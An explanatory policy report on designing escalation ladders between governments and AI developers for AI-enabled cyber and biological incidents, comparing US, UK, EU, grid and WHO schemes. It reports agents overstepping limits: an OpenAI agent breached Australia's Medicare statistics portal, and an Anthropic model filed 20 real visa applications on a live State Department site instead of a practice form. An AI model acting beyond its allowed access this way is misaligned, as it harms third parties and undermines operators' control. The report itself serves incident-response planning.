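# Escalation ladders for AI-related cyber and biosecurity incidents agreed between governments and industry

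## What an escalation ladder is and what exists for AI incidents

An escalation ladder is a set of response levels that the parties to an emergency decide on before it happens. Each level has a trigger, an action and someone responsible for taking it. Health agencies, power grid operators and cyber defence agencies all use some kind of escalation ladder. For AI, the open question is whether governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) can agree on one for cyberattacks and biological misuse that involve those models.

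A 2023 decision about H5N1 bird flu shows how escalation works, although it didn't involve AI. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, recounts that the White House Situation Room reported that the virus had infected a father and killed his daughter in a remote Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden immediately. If these were the first cases of a pandemic, the government would have to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi advised waiting. The officials had already agreed that sustained human-to-human transmission would mean an emergency had begun. They compared surveillance data from emergency rooms near the village with data from earlier years and found nothing unexpectedly high. Nobody alerted the president, and Panjabi promised to come back if the facts changed.

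This is one participant's recollection, in an article that argues for using the same method in AI, and waiting did no harm in this case. It is decent evidence that a trigger can stop officials from overreacting to frightening but incomplete news. The same trigger might fire too late in a real outbreak, because a virus that spreads steadily between people is already past the stage when it is easiest to contain.

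The story contains most parts of a ladder. A *level* is one step, here the step from routine watching to a presidential briefing. The *trigger* is the observable fact that moves an incident to another level. The *action* is what follows, and the *responsible party* is whoever must take it. Here, Panjabi judged the evidence, and the national security adviser would have taken it to the president. The story doesn't include a *deadline*, the time by which the responsible party must act, or a *stand-down*, the return to a lower level on criteria the parties set in advance.

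A few officials in one building can manage without agreed rules for reporting an incident and standing down afterwards, but companies and agencies that rarely speak to each other probably need them. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. An agreed deadline and a named recipient would have dealt with both failures. Stand-down rules matter because a company has a reason not to switch off a service if it doesn't know when it may switch it back on.

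### Scales, thresholds and Kahn's ladder

People often use "escalation ladder" for things that lack some of these parts. A severity scale, for example, only grades how bad an event is. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that is closer to a ladder because it uses severity along with other criteria to decide how to handle an incident. On its severity scale, 4 means severe and 5 means catastrophic. An incident rated 4 or above goes to "escalate", meaning international coordination, if containing it also requires work across borders. A near miss (an event that caused no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so) goes to "alert" if it exposes a weakness that other systems share. Incidents that meet none of the tests go to "discard".

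A capability threshold is a measured ability of a model, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, that obliges the developer to add safeguards whether or not anyone has misused the model. An escalation ladder responds to events, so either can be triggered without the other. A very dangerous model may go a year without an incident, while a weaker one may contribute to a serious attack. Bill Gates warned in 2026 that AI had crossed a threshold for bio-attack capability, and Panjabi complains that nothing followed because nobody had decided beforehand what should happen at that point. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergency preparedness, likewise finds that no US federal plan covers what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

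The same distinction applies to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), which proposes that US agencies set hazard levels for AI, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Each level would carry its own safeguards. These levels would grade models, so even if Congress or the agencies adopted the proposal, someone would still have to write a plan for what to do when an incident begins.

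The phrase "escalation ladder" also has an older, military sense. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn set out 44 rungs of conflict between states, from a diplomatic crisis to all-out nuclear war. Kahn's adversaries climb to make each other back down, whereas the parties to an incident ladder are supposed to be on the same side, and climbing brings more help and tighter controls. Both kinds of escalation could occur in one incident if a government suspected another of being behind an AI-enabled attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) discusses an incident line on AI risk meant for roughly this problem, which US officials announced plans for before the US–China summit of September 2026. The line would connect two states, so it differs from a ladder between a government and its own AI companies.

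### Sharing, reporting and responding

A ladder also has to connect three activities with similar names. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes them by timing, direction and purpose. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

*Information sharing* is the continuing exchange of warnings and findings among developers, researchers and governments. It depends on trust and usually happens before anything has gone wrong. *Incident reporting* is formal notice to an authority, typically from a company to its regulator, that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. A law or an agreement usually requires it. *Incident response* is the real-time work of containing the incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it. The affected company's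 own technical, legal and security teams do most of this work.

The Forum's warnings about mixing these up apply directly to the design of a ladder. If telling other companies about a weakness automatically triggers a duty to report to a regulator, companies will tell each other less. If a reporting deadline assumes that the company already knows the root cause, the report will be unreliable or late. Receiving reports also does not give an authority the staff or plans to act on them. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, which gives them an interest in narrow definitions. Slides from the Frontier Model Forum note that the Forum itself takes no part in mandatory reporting. The last warning is harder to attribute to self-interest, because The Future Society, which wants more government capacity, makes the same point about the reporting laws in California, New York and the EU.

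The interests diverge over near misses. The Forum would leave most of them to voluntary sharing because it fears that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports among minor ones. Gomez and colleagues include them in the formal scheme and point out that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses. A ladder could draw on both approaches by having a near miss trigger a low level whose only action is a confidential warning.

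### Attacks on AI and incidents that AI causes

The parties also have to decide what counts as an AI incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a May 2026 workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, proposed two categories. In the first, AI is the object, meaning that someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, for example by stealing a model, poisoning its training data or feeding it inputs that hijack its behaviour. In the second, AI is the subject, meaning that its development, use or malfunction causes harm in some other way. The paper's examples of this include a model that helps a criminal create a bioweapon and a state that runs offensive cyber operations through many accounts with one AI provider. A ladder for AI-enabled incidents mainly covers the second category.

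This distinction is useful because it determines who leads the response. When an attacker steals a model, the developer is the victim, the evidence is largely on its own systems, and ordinary cybersecurity practice covers much of the work. When someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital is the victim and may not know that AI was involved. An incident can move from the first category to the second, as when a thief uses a stolen model in an attack. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) adds that, within a single cyber incident, AI may be the target or may be used to deceive, either by writing better phishing messages for the attacker or by running a decoy for the defender.

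Agents that act on their own fit the scheme less well. In tests across May and August 2026, an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic disclosed the episode itself. The episode hardly counts as an incident under a definition that requires harm. It fits much better under the "SI control incident" in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. That term covers significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromise the operator's controls.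 Because the definition depends on a breach of control, escalation could begin before anyone was hurt if a ladder adopted it.

NIST has kept its two categories, but its guidance does not yet fully reflect them. In November 2026, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed an update of NIST's main guide to cybersecurity incident response as future work.

### Why cyber and biological incidents need different ladders

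The point at which action is useful differs between cyber and biosecurity incidents, so a single set of levels would not suit both well, although it would be simpler to negotiate.

Cyber incidents move fast, and the UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could play out "quicker and wider" than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. A cyber ladder therefore needs actions that a duty officer can take within hours, on authority granted in advance. Biological misuse starts more slowly, because a person with a dangerous protocol from a chatbot still needs synthesised DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and Panjabi stresses that AI has not removed those barriers. There may be weeks in which to intervene, but prevention is no longer possible once something contagious has been released.

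Cyber and biological incidents also differ in how easily people can reverse the damage. Engineers can usually isolate a compromised network and rebuild it from backups, though they cannot make stolen data secret again, whereas nobody can recall a biological virus once it is spreading. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends prompt response and containment for harms that are frequent and spread rapidly. For harms that are widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the means to shut the system down. Most cyber incidents fit the first description, and an engineered pandemic fits the second.

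Evidence of a biological incident is also spread across more organisations than evidence of a cyberattack. In a cyberattack, the developer has records of how someone used the model and the victim has records of the intrusion, so the two can often reconstruct the event together. In a biological incident, the developer sees the conversation, a DNA synthesis company sees an order, a laboratory sees an experiment, and a health agency sees patients, but a cluster of flu cases in an emergency room looks the same whether or not a model was involved.

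Gomez and colleagues argue that a pre-harm trigger, which applies before anyone has confirmed damage, is justified when three conditions hold together: the window for intervention is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The World Health Organization already has such a rule for disease, which requires a country to notify it of even one case of smallpox. The second and third conditions fit biological incidents better than most cyberattacks. The narrow window fits cyber incidents more obviously, although a missed window in a biological incident does not reopen.

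The framework's own trial on ten incidents gives a small hint of what happens when one set of criteria is used for every kind of incident. An AI-assisted, state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation. An alleged plot to use ricin, a poison from castor beans, was marked "discard", even though help with such weapons is among the framework's grounds for immediate escalation. One case of each kind proves little, but in an actual ladder, someone should review a case like the ricin plot before it is discarded.

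### What exists in late 2026

No government and frontier developer had publicly adopted a joint escalation ladder for AI-enabled cyber or biological incidents by early December 2026. The closest thing to an agreement between the two sides is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its signatories promised safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). These commitments are voluntary and don't include response levels.

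More may come from the White House task force on AI. In October it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents to federal officials. It also commissioned a risk report on both cybersecurity and biosecurity, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* at the start of the group's 120-day term. The headline of Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, calls the administration's demand for disclosure a mandate. That word may be too strong, because seven weeks later Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report such breakouts.

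Companies have their own incident procedures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the chipmaker Nvidia 75% for its procedures, which include cutting off access to a model, rolling it back to an earlier version and running safety drills. A company can write such procedures alone, and no agency has to act when the company starts them. Industry has also written shared guidance, such as the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025).

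Other countries are not obviously ahead. The World Internet Conference reviewed 24 of them up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in regulation. Proposals are more common. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), for example, calls for preparing for severe cross-border incidents.

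| Part | What it could contribute to a ladder | Status, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Law, in force | Fischer and Presta |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Reports within 72 hours | Law, effective from early 2027 | Fischer and Presta |
| EU AI Act | Reports of serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" | Law, in force | Fischer and Presta |
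| White House Accord | Safety teams, auditors, controls, board reviews | Voluntary commitment | Stan |
| Agreement among Forum members | Exchange of vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Voluntary commitment | Frontier Model Forum |
| Key practices for training and evaluation | Ten practices, among them notifying government | Guidance | NIST, NSA and CISA |
| Industry incident response framework | Advice for defenders | Guidance | Coalition for Secure AI |
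| US federal process for flagging incidents | A route from developers to federal officials | Proposal, in design | Hoefer |
| Common hazard scale | Graded safeguards for models | Proposal | *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* |
| UK near-miss reporting | Early warning from events without serious harm | Proposal, under consideration | Cabinet Office |

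## Response levels for cyberattacks and power shortages

Governments have graded cyberattacks on numbered scales for about a decade, and North American grid operators have used numbered alerts for power shortages for longer. Both are useful models for the cyber half of an AI escalation ladder. The cyber scales mostly help officials describe an attack, while the grid alerts require an operator to respond to a shortage. Whether a level requires someone to act probably matters more than how many levels a scheme has.

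### The US severity schema

The US government grades cyber incidents on the six colour-coded levels of the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. Most of the levels depend on how likely an incident is to harm certain national interests: the country's security, its economy, its relations with other states, and the health, safety, civil liberties and confidence of its people. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads civilian cyber defence in the United States, define each colour. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, matches the colours to numbers.

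| Level | Colour | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed, or of no consequence | The affected organisation handles it |
| 1 | Green (low) | Unlikely to affect the national interests | The affected organisation handles it, with routine help if needed |
| 2 | Yellow (medium) | May affect them | Agencies may begin to coordinate, under a draft plan from 2024 |
| 3 | Orange (high) | Likely to affect them demonstrably | The incident is "significant", and agencies may form a joint group |
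| 4 | Red (severe) | Likely to affect them significantly | As at level 3 |
| 5 | Black (emergency) | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure, stable government or American lives | As at level 3 |

The definitions of two levels can differ by only a word or two, such as "may" at yellow and "likely" at orange. Ransomware at one dental practice would probably stay at level 1, but the same software in a regional water company's control system could reach level 3 before anyone lost water.

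CISA reduces guesswork by calculating each incident's score from eight attributes. The victim supplies some of them, such as which services have failed, what data the attacker took and how hard recovery will be. CISA's analysts judge who the attacker is, how much other sectors depend on the victim, and how a total loss of the victim's service would affect the country. Few victims could make those judgements, so a company that grades its own incident may well rate it too low.

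CISSM's *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a brief from a research centre at the University of Maryland, criticises the presidential directive behind the schema for giving officials no standard method of ranking incidents. CISA's score partly addresses this. But CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), the draft plan in the table, still treats the schema as a qualitative starting point for discussion and says that two sectors may grade an incident differently. Many agencies that oversee individual sectors have written their own versions of the schema. An AI-enabled attack on banks, hospitals and pipelines at once could therefore receive several different grades.

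### What level 3 sets in motion

Level 3 is the important step because an incident at that level counts as "significant" under Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016. The White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) defines a significant incident as one likely to cause demonstrable harm to roughly the same list of national interests. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, which followed that December, equates this with a rating of 3 or more.

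Because the definition includes the word "likely", it can trigger a response before any harm occurs, at least on paper. It also covers groups of related incidents that are serious only when taken together, and a cyber incident may include a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit. So if a model found a dangerous flaw in widely used software, the process could in principle start before anyone attacked. The definition does not cover most biological misuse, because a chatbot that helps someone make a toxin hasn't endangered a computer or the data on it.

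An incident could reach level 3 or 4 without a Cyber Unified Coordination Group forming, even though the group is the main instrument for responding to "significant" incidents at level 3. The group is a temporary body in which federal agencies plan the response together. The directive requires one only when a significant incident affects companies on a Department of Homeland Security list, which covers companies where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. In other cases, senior officials on the National Security Council (NSC) can order a group, as can the Cyber Response Group, a standing White House committee of agencies. Any two of that committee's regular members can also request one.

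Each agency in a group assigns senior executives, staff and resources to it, but keeps its existing legal authority and control over its own assets. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) gave agencies 90 days to write surge procedures for incidents that exceed their normal capacity, covering leadership, support staff, facilities and contact points. Frontier developers could easily adopt similar procedures, which would have helped in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox.

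The directive splits the federal work into lines of effort:

- **Threat response** covers investigating, collecting evidence, finding other victims and disrupting the attacker. The Justice Department leads it through the FBI.
- **Asset response** means technical help for the victims and for others with the same weakness. The Department of Homeland Security leads it, and CISA now does the work.
- **Intelligence support** means building a shared picture of the threat and finding gaps in what officials know. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it.

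A federal agency or private company under attack manages the effects on its own operations. According to the 2016 plan, a company's work usually includes keeping the business running, protecting privacy, managing its liability, meeting any legal duty to notify and dealing with the press. The government typically stays informed but takes no part in this work. Under the plan, reporting the attack to the FBI, CISA or the company's regulator is voluntary unless a separate law or contract requires it. Officials generally leave it to the company to tell the public and other affected firms.

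Companies also have some say over the level. Under the 2016 plan, the three federal centres that lead the response assess severity together, and Homeland Security may consult industry bodies and infrastructure operators. Under the 2024 draft, the agencies in the Cyber Response Group would decide by consensus, with the NSC settling disagreements. That might make ratings more consistent, but the group normally includes more than a dozen departments and agencies and could be too slow for an attack that AI agents carry out in an afternoon.

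### The 2024 redraft

CISA does not appear to have finalised the draft, so the 2016 plan, written before large language models existed as products, is very probably still in effect. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) scheduled the finished plan for the end of 2024, but by then CISA had released only a draft for public comment. The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan* gave 15 January 2025 as the deadline for comments, but CISA's *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)* shows that the period ran until 14 February. CISA's *NCIRP Background* then expected a final version in 2025 and kept the 2016 plan in effect until it arrived. In August 2025 CISA's website still offered only the draft. Matthews was still calling it a draft in late 2026, which is consistent with the other sources but isn't strong evidence on its own, because Newsweek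 produced that article with an AI assistant.

Finalising the draft would change less than its title implies, because it would be voluntary for everyone outside the federal government and describes itself as a flexible framework, with no step-by-step procedure. But it would start at level 2, earlier than the 2016 threshold for a significant incident. CISA could then bring affected companies and their suppliers together through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. The collaborative has also produced a voluntary playbook for AI incidents.

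The mechanism in the draft that most resembles an escalation ladder comes from a separate law, the Cyber Response and Recovery Act. The Secretary of Homeland Security can declare a significant incident if ordinary resources are likely to be insufficient, which opens a dedicated fund. The declaration expires after 120 days unless the secretary renews it. Under the draft, officials decide the conditions for ending the wider response while it is under way. An expiry date seems the better model for AI, particularly for restrictions on a commercial service, because whoever wants to keep the restrictions has to justify renewing them.

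### Britain's six categories

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) numbers its categories in the opposite direction, so 1 is the worst. It set up the framework in 2018 and applies it uniformly to government, infrastructure, charities, schools, businesses and individuals. Only the NCSC and its law enforcement counterparts, including the National Crime Agency, can assign a category.

The categories depend heavily on who the victim is. Category 1, a national cyber emergency, means sustained disruption to essential services or damage to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Category 2 covers serious effects on central government, essential services, the economy or a large share of the population. Categories 3, 4 and 5 cover serious effects on large, medium-sized and small organisations respectively, and category 6 covers attacks on individuals.

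The British scheme also lists a typical responder for each category, which makes it more practical for a victim than the American one. Ministers take strategic charge of a category 1 emergency. At category 3 the NCSC leads and offers remote analysis and on-site support, while at category 6 a victim can usually expect only the local police, as ITPro's *NCSC unveils new cyber attack classification system* reported when the scheme began. These are the normal responses, and a category does not oblige the victim to do anything.

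The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025. It put 204 of them in the top three categories, up from 89 the year before. Of the 204, 18 were category 2. Some of the rise may come from better reporting, but the figures still help anyone designing a ladder estimate the workload at each level. A ladder could perhaps require a minister's attention for the 18 category 2 incidents, but not for all 204, which is about four a week.

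This way of grading would underrate some AI incidents. If an agent probed thousands of small firms and did little damage at each, the attacks might be graded as thousands of separate category 5 or 6 incidents unless someone at the NCSC or the police noticed that they were connected.

### The EU's numerical thresholds

The EU leaves less to judgement in its rules for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and a supplementary regulation, 2024/1772, fixes when an incident becomes "major". The incident must affect a critical service. It is then major if an attacker has got into the firm's systems in a way that may lead to data losses, or if it meets at least two of these criteria:

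- **Clients and transactions:** it affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the financial counterparties, or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value. Harm to a client or counterparty that the firm considers especially important also counts.
- **Duration:** it lasts more than 24 hours, or takes down a service that supports a critical function for more than 2 hours.
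- **Geography:** it has an impact in two or more member states.
- **Cost:** it costs the firm more than €100,000, or is likely to.
- **Data:** it damages the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data badly enough to hurt the business or its compliance with the law.
- **Reputation:** it attracts media coverage or repeated complaints, for example.

If a bank's payment system fails for three hours and 12% of its clients can't pay anyone, the incident is major, whether the cause was a Russian hacker or a bad software update. Two people with the same facts should classify an incident the same way, which is not true under the American or British scheme. The weakness is that nobody knows an outage will last 24 hours until it nearly has, so duration is a poor trigger for an urgent response.

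Under DORA, incidents that are individually too small to be major also count as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and collectively meet the criteria. All but the smallest firms must check for this every month.

The principle suits AI-enabled attacks, but the rule applies only within each firm. If attackers used one model to steal a little from each of 30 banks, every bank would add up only its own losses, and possibly none would reach the threshold. The model's developer might be the only party that could see all 30 thefts. The American definition covers groups of related incidents at different victims but gives no method for adding them up. An AI ladder would need to count across victims and make the developer responsible for counting.

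Under DORA, a firm must report a major incident to its supervisor by set deadlines. The classification itself does not require the firm to contain the incident in a particular way, or the supervisor to help.

### Energy Emergency Alerts and the Texas blackouts

Power grids use an alert scheme in which the level determines the action. Supply and demand must match from second to second, and a serious mismatch can damage equipment and black out a region. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body that writes binding standards for the industry, therefore defines three levels of Energy Emergency Alert. Only a reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area, can declare one.

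| Alert | Trigger | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All available generation is in use, and the operator is worried about keeping its required reserves | Stops non-guaranteed sales of power to others |
| 2 | The operator can no longer meet its expected energy needs | Appeals to the public to use less, reduces voltage, cuts off customers who have agreed to interruptions |
| 3 | The operator can't keep its minimum reserves, and forced blackouts are imminent or under way | Disconnects ordinary customers to save the rest of the grid |

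The coordinator ends the emergency by declaring level 0.

Texas went through all three levels in little more than an hour in February 2021, when a severe winter storm froze power stations and gas equipment while people turned up their heating. At the time, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, issued alert 1 when reserves fell below 2,300 megawatts and alert 2 when they fell below 1,750. It declared alert 1 at 12:15 a.m. on 15 February, alert 2 at 1:07 and alert 3 at about 1:20, when it ordered local utilities to disconnect 1,000 megawatts of demand.

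Power stations kept failing, and the grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, fell below 59.4 for more than four minutes. Had it stayed that low for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected automatically to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have collapsed. ERCOT ordered further cuts, which totalled 10,500 megawatts by shortly after 2 a.m. and peaked at 20,000 megawatts, the largest deliberate blackout in US history. Forced cuts continued until late on 17 February, and ERCOT returned to normal operations on the 19th.

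The alerts served their narrow purpose. ERCOT's control room could cut power to whole neighbourhoods in the middle of the night without asking the governor, because existing rules gave it that authority and set each utility's share of the cuts. No AI company or cyber agency seems to have comparable authority.

The alerts did not prevent a disaster, and they could not have thawed frozen power stations. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to the joint inquiry by NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Alert 2 lasted about 13 minutes, which left very little time for a public appeal to work at one in the morning. An AI ladder should therefore let an incident go straight to a high level.

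The blackouts also made the shortage worse. Utilities cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied the power stations, because nobody had marked those facilities as critical. Suspending access to an AI model could similarly make a cyberattack worse if a hospital's security team was using the model to defend against it. The parties should agree beforehand which users keep their access.

### Which schemes compel action

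| Scheme | Who or what sets the level | What someone must then do | Industry's part in writing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US schema and Directive 41 | Federal officials, helped by a score | Agencies must form a group in the most dangerous infrastructure cases; companies have no new duty | Consultation on the plan |
| UK categories | The NCSC or law enforcement | No fixed duty, but a typical responder for each category | No formal role in assigning categories; its part in drafting is unclear |
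| DORA | Numerical thresholds, which the firm applies | The firm reports to its supervisor | Public consultation on the thresholds |
| Energy Emergency Alerts | The reliability coordinator, on set conditions | The operator saves power and, if necessary, cuts off customers | Industry experts draft the standard and industry votes on it |

The American and British schemes mainly classify incidents, while DORA also requires a report. Only the grid alerts require someone to act on the emergency itself.

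Industry's influence varies just as much. The annex to Directive 41 required Homeland Security to consult infrastructure owners and industry councils about the 2016 plan. The Record reported that more than 150 experts from 66 organisations took part in work on the 2024 draft and that CISA held three public listening sessions. This was serious consultation, but the government controlled the drafting, and the plan doesn't bind companies. Under NERC's process, industry specialists draft a standard, which needs a two-thirds majority in a weighted industry ballot. FERC then decides whether to approve it, and companies that break an approved standard risk fines.

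So the scheme that industry did most to write also binds it most tightly. This is some evidence that rules drafted by companies need not be weak, but it doesn't show that AI companies would write equally strict ones.

Grid companies share one physical system, so an operator that ignores a shortage can black out its neighbours and itself. They can also measure shortages in megawatts. AI developers compete, may not suffer when a rival's model causes harm, and have no agreed unit for an incident's severity. They would need some other pressure to act, such as a law, a contract or the threat of losing government business.

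### SolarWinds

The SolarWinds breach is a good test because it was a serious attack and Directive 41 was in force at the time. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), by Congress's audit agency, GAO, dates the breach to January 2019, when attackers first entered the network of SolarWinds, a Texas software company. The US government later identified the attackers as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They hid a backdoor in a genuine version of the company's network management software, and from early 2020 they used it to get into federal agencies and private companies.

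CISA first alerted agencies in December 2020, after the security company FireEye discovered the intrusion in its own systems. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group within days. Nearly all of the delay was therefore in detection, and better response levels would not have shortened it, because an event nobody has noticed cannot trigger a response. For an AI ladder, this is a reason to put effort into the lowest level, where a developer or security company reports something odd before anyone knows how serious it is.

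Classification later went wrong in a different way. Under CISA's guidelines, each affected agency decides whether it has had a "major incident", which it must report to Congress within seven days. CISA can only suggest that label, and does so at the orange level. SC Magazine's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* reports that 19 agencies did not report SolarWinds as major. Some said it fell outside the official definition, two had found no compromised systems or data, and 16 gave no further explanation.

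Some of the 19 were probably right, because the White House counted only nine federal agencies that the attackers had actually breached. But the arrangement could not show that a modest problem at one agency was part of a national emergency. It would be better for one body to set one level for the whole incident, while each victim separately reports its own damage.

Agencies told GAO that sharing information was often slow and difficult, and that some had not preserved enough data for investigators. But when attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in early 2021, a second coordination group included several private partners more fully than earlier groups had, and agencies reported that this made their response more efficient. The 2024 draft still foresees outside participation in these groups only "in limited circumstances". That seems a strange conclusion, since in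 an AI-enabled attack the developer may hold the best evidence and be the only party able to shut off the attacker's access.

The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) announced in April that the SolarWinds and Exchange groups were standing down, because far more systems had been patched and there were fewer victims. The annex to Directive 41 calls for a review after every such group dissolves, with a report within 30 days. The NSC carried out a 60-day review of SolarWinds, but multiple officials told GAO that there would be no formal review of Exchange, which had the more successful partnership to learn from.

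## Pandemic alert levels and what they triggered

The closest thing to an escalation ladder for biological incidents is the International Health Regulations, an agreement among 196 countries that the World Health Organization (WHO) administers. The Regulations contain a fairly precise rule for when a country must report an outbreak. The next level is a declaration of international emergency, which depends on the judgement of WHO's director-general and obliges governments to do very little. Declarations in 2009, 2014 and 2020 all had problems, for different reasons.

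### When a country must report an outbreak

Countries decide whether to report by using a one-page flowchart in Annex 2 of the Regulations, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) reproduces with the latest changes. Officials start with the disease:

- **Always notify:** smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. One case is enough.
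- **Always assess:** cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola, and diseases of special regional concern, such as dengue.
- **Assess anything else that might matter internationally:** this includes events with an unknown cause. The 2024 amendments added clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, which would describe the first COVID-19 patients in Wuhan.

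The threshold for reporting an outbreak can be lower than the threshold for acting on it. The first rule required Cambodia to report its 2023 H5N1 cases to WHO, even though the White House saw no need to alert the president.

For the other two groups, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
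4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The annex's examples make it fairly easy to answer yes. An event can count as serious even when few or no people are ill, if the pathogen could cause an epidemic. Inquiries from foreign officials or the international media are enough for a yes to the fourth question. A country can therefore meet the test without knowing what caused the outbreak or how many people have been infected.

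A country has 24 hours to notify WHO, but the period starts only when it has assessed the information, so slow officials can delay a report for days without missing the deadline. WHO (2023) compiled proposals from several countries, including the United States, India and Russia, to limit the assessment to 48 hours. The final amendments left that limit out of the notification rule and only require every country to develop the ability to meet it. Under the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the 24 hours start only when a listed disease is confirmed, and officials need the health ministry's approval to notify. They may talk to WHO earlier if they strongly suspect a case.

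WHO can act on reports from other sources before a country notifies it. It can ask the government to verify them, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. If the government then refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries, which was only an option before the 2024 amendments. Otherwise, WHO generally doesn't share a country's notification with other governments until the event becomes an emergency or there is clear evidence that it is spreading. This gives countries some reason to report early.

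### The Ebola outbreak of May 2026

An outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 shows how the questions work. It involved Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, so Congolese officials had to use the flowchart. The facts in WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) give these answers:

| Question | Facts by 16 May 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
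| Serious? | 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri province; no approved vaccine or treatment for this virus | Yes |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Clusters of deaths in communities across several health zones | Probably yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Two travellers from Congo tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital | Yes |
| Risk of restrictions? | Many countries restricted travel during the 2014 Ebola epidemic | Yes |

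The answer to two of these questions would have been yes as soon as a laboratory confirmed Ebola, long before anyone carried the virus to Kampala. The questions are good for getting an outbreak reported to WHO, but they are little help in deciding how big the response should be.

On 17 May the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency after consulting both governments but before convening the committee of outside experts that normally advises on such decisions. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) followed on 22 May with temporary recommendations. The declaration also started the countdown for the 100 Days Mission, an effort by governments and drug companies to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of such a declaration. The mission's secretariat, IPPS, announced the start of the countdown in *Day Zero* (2026).

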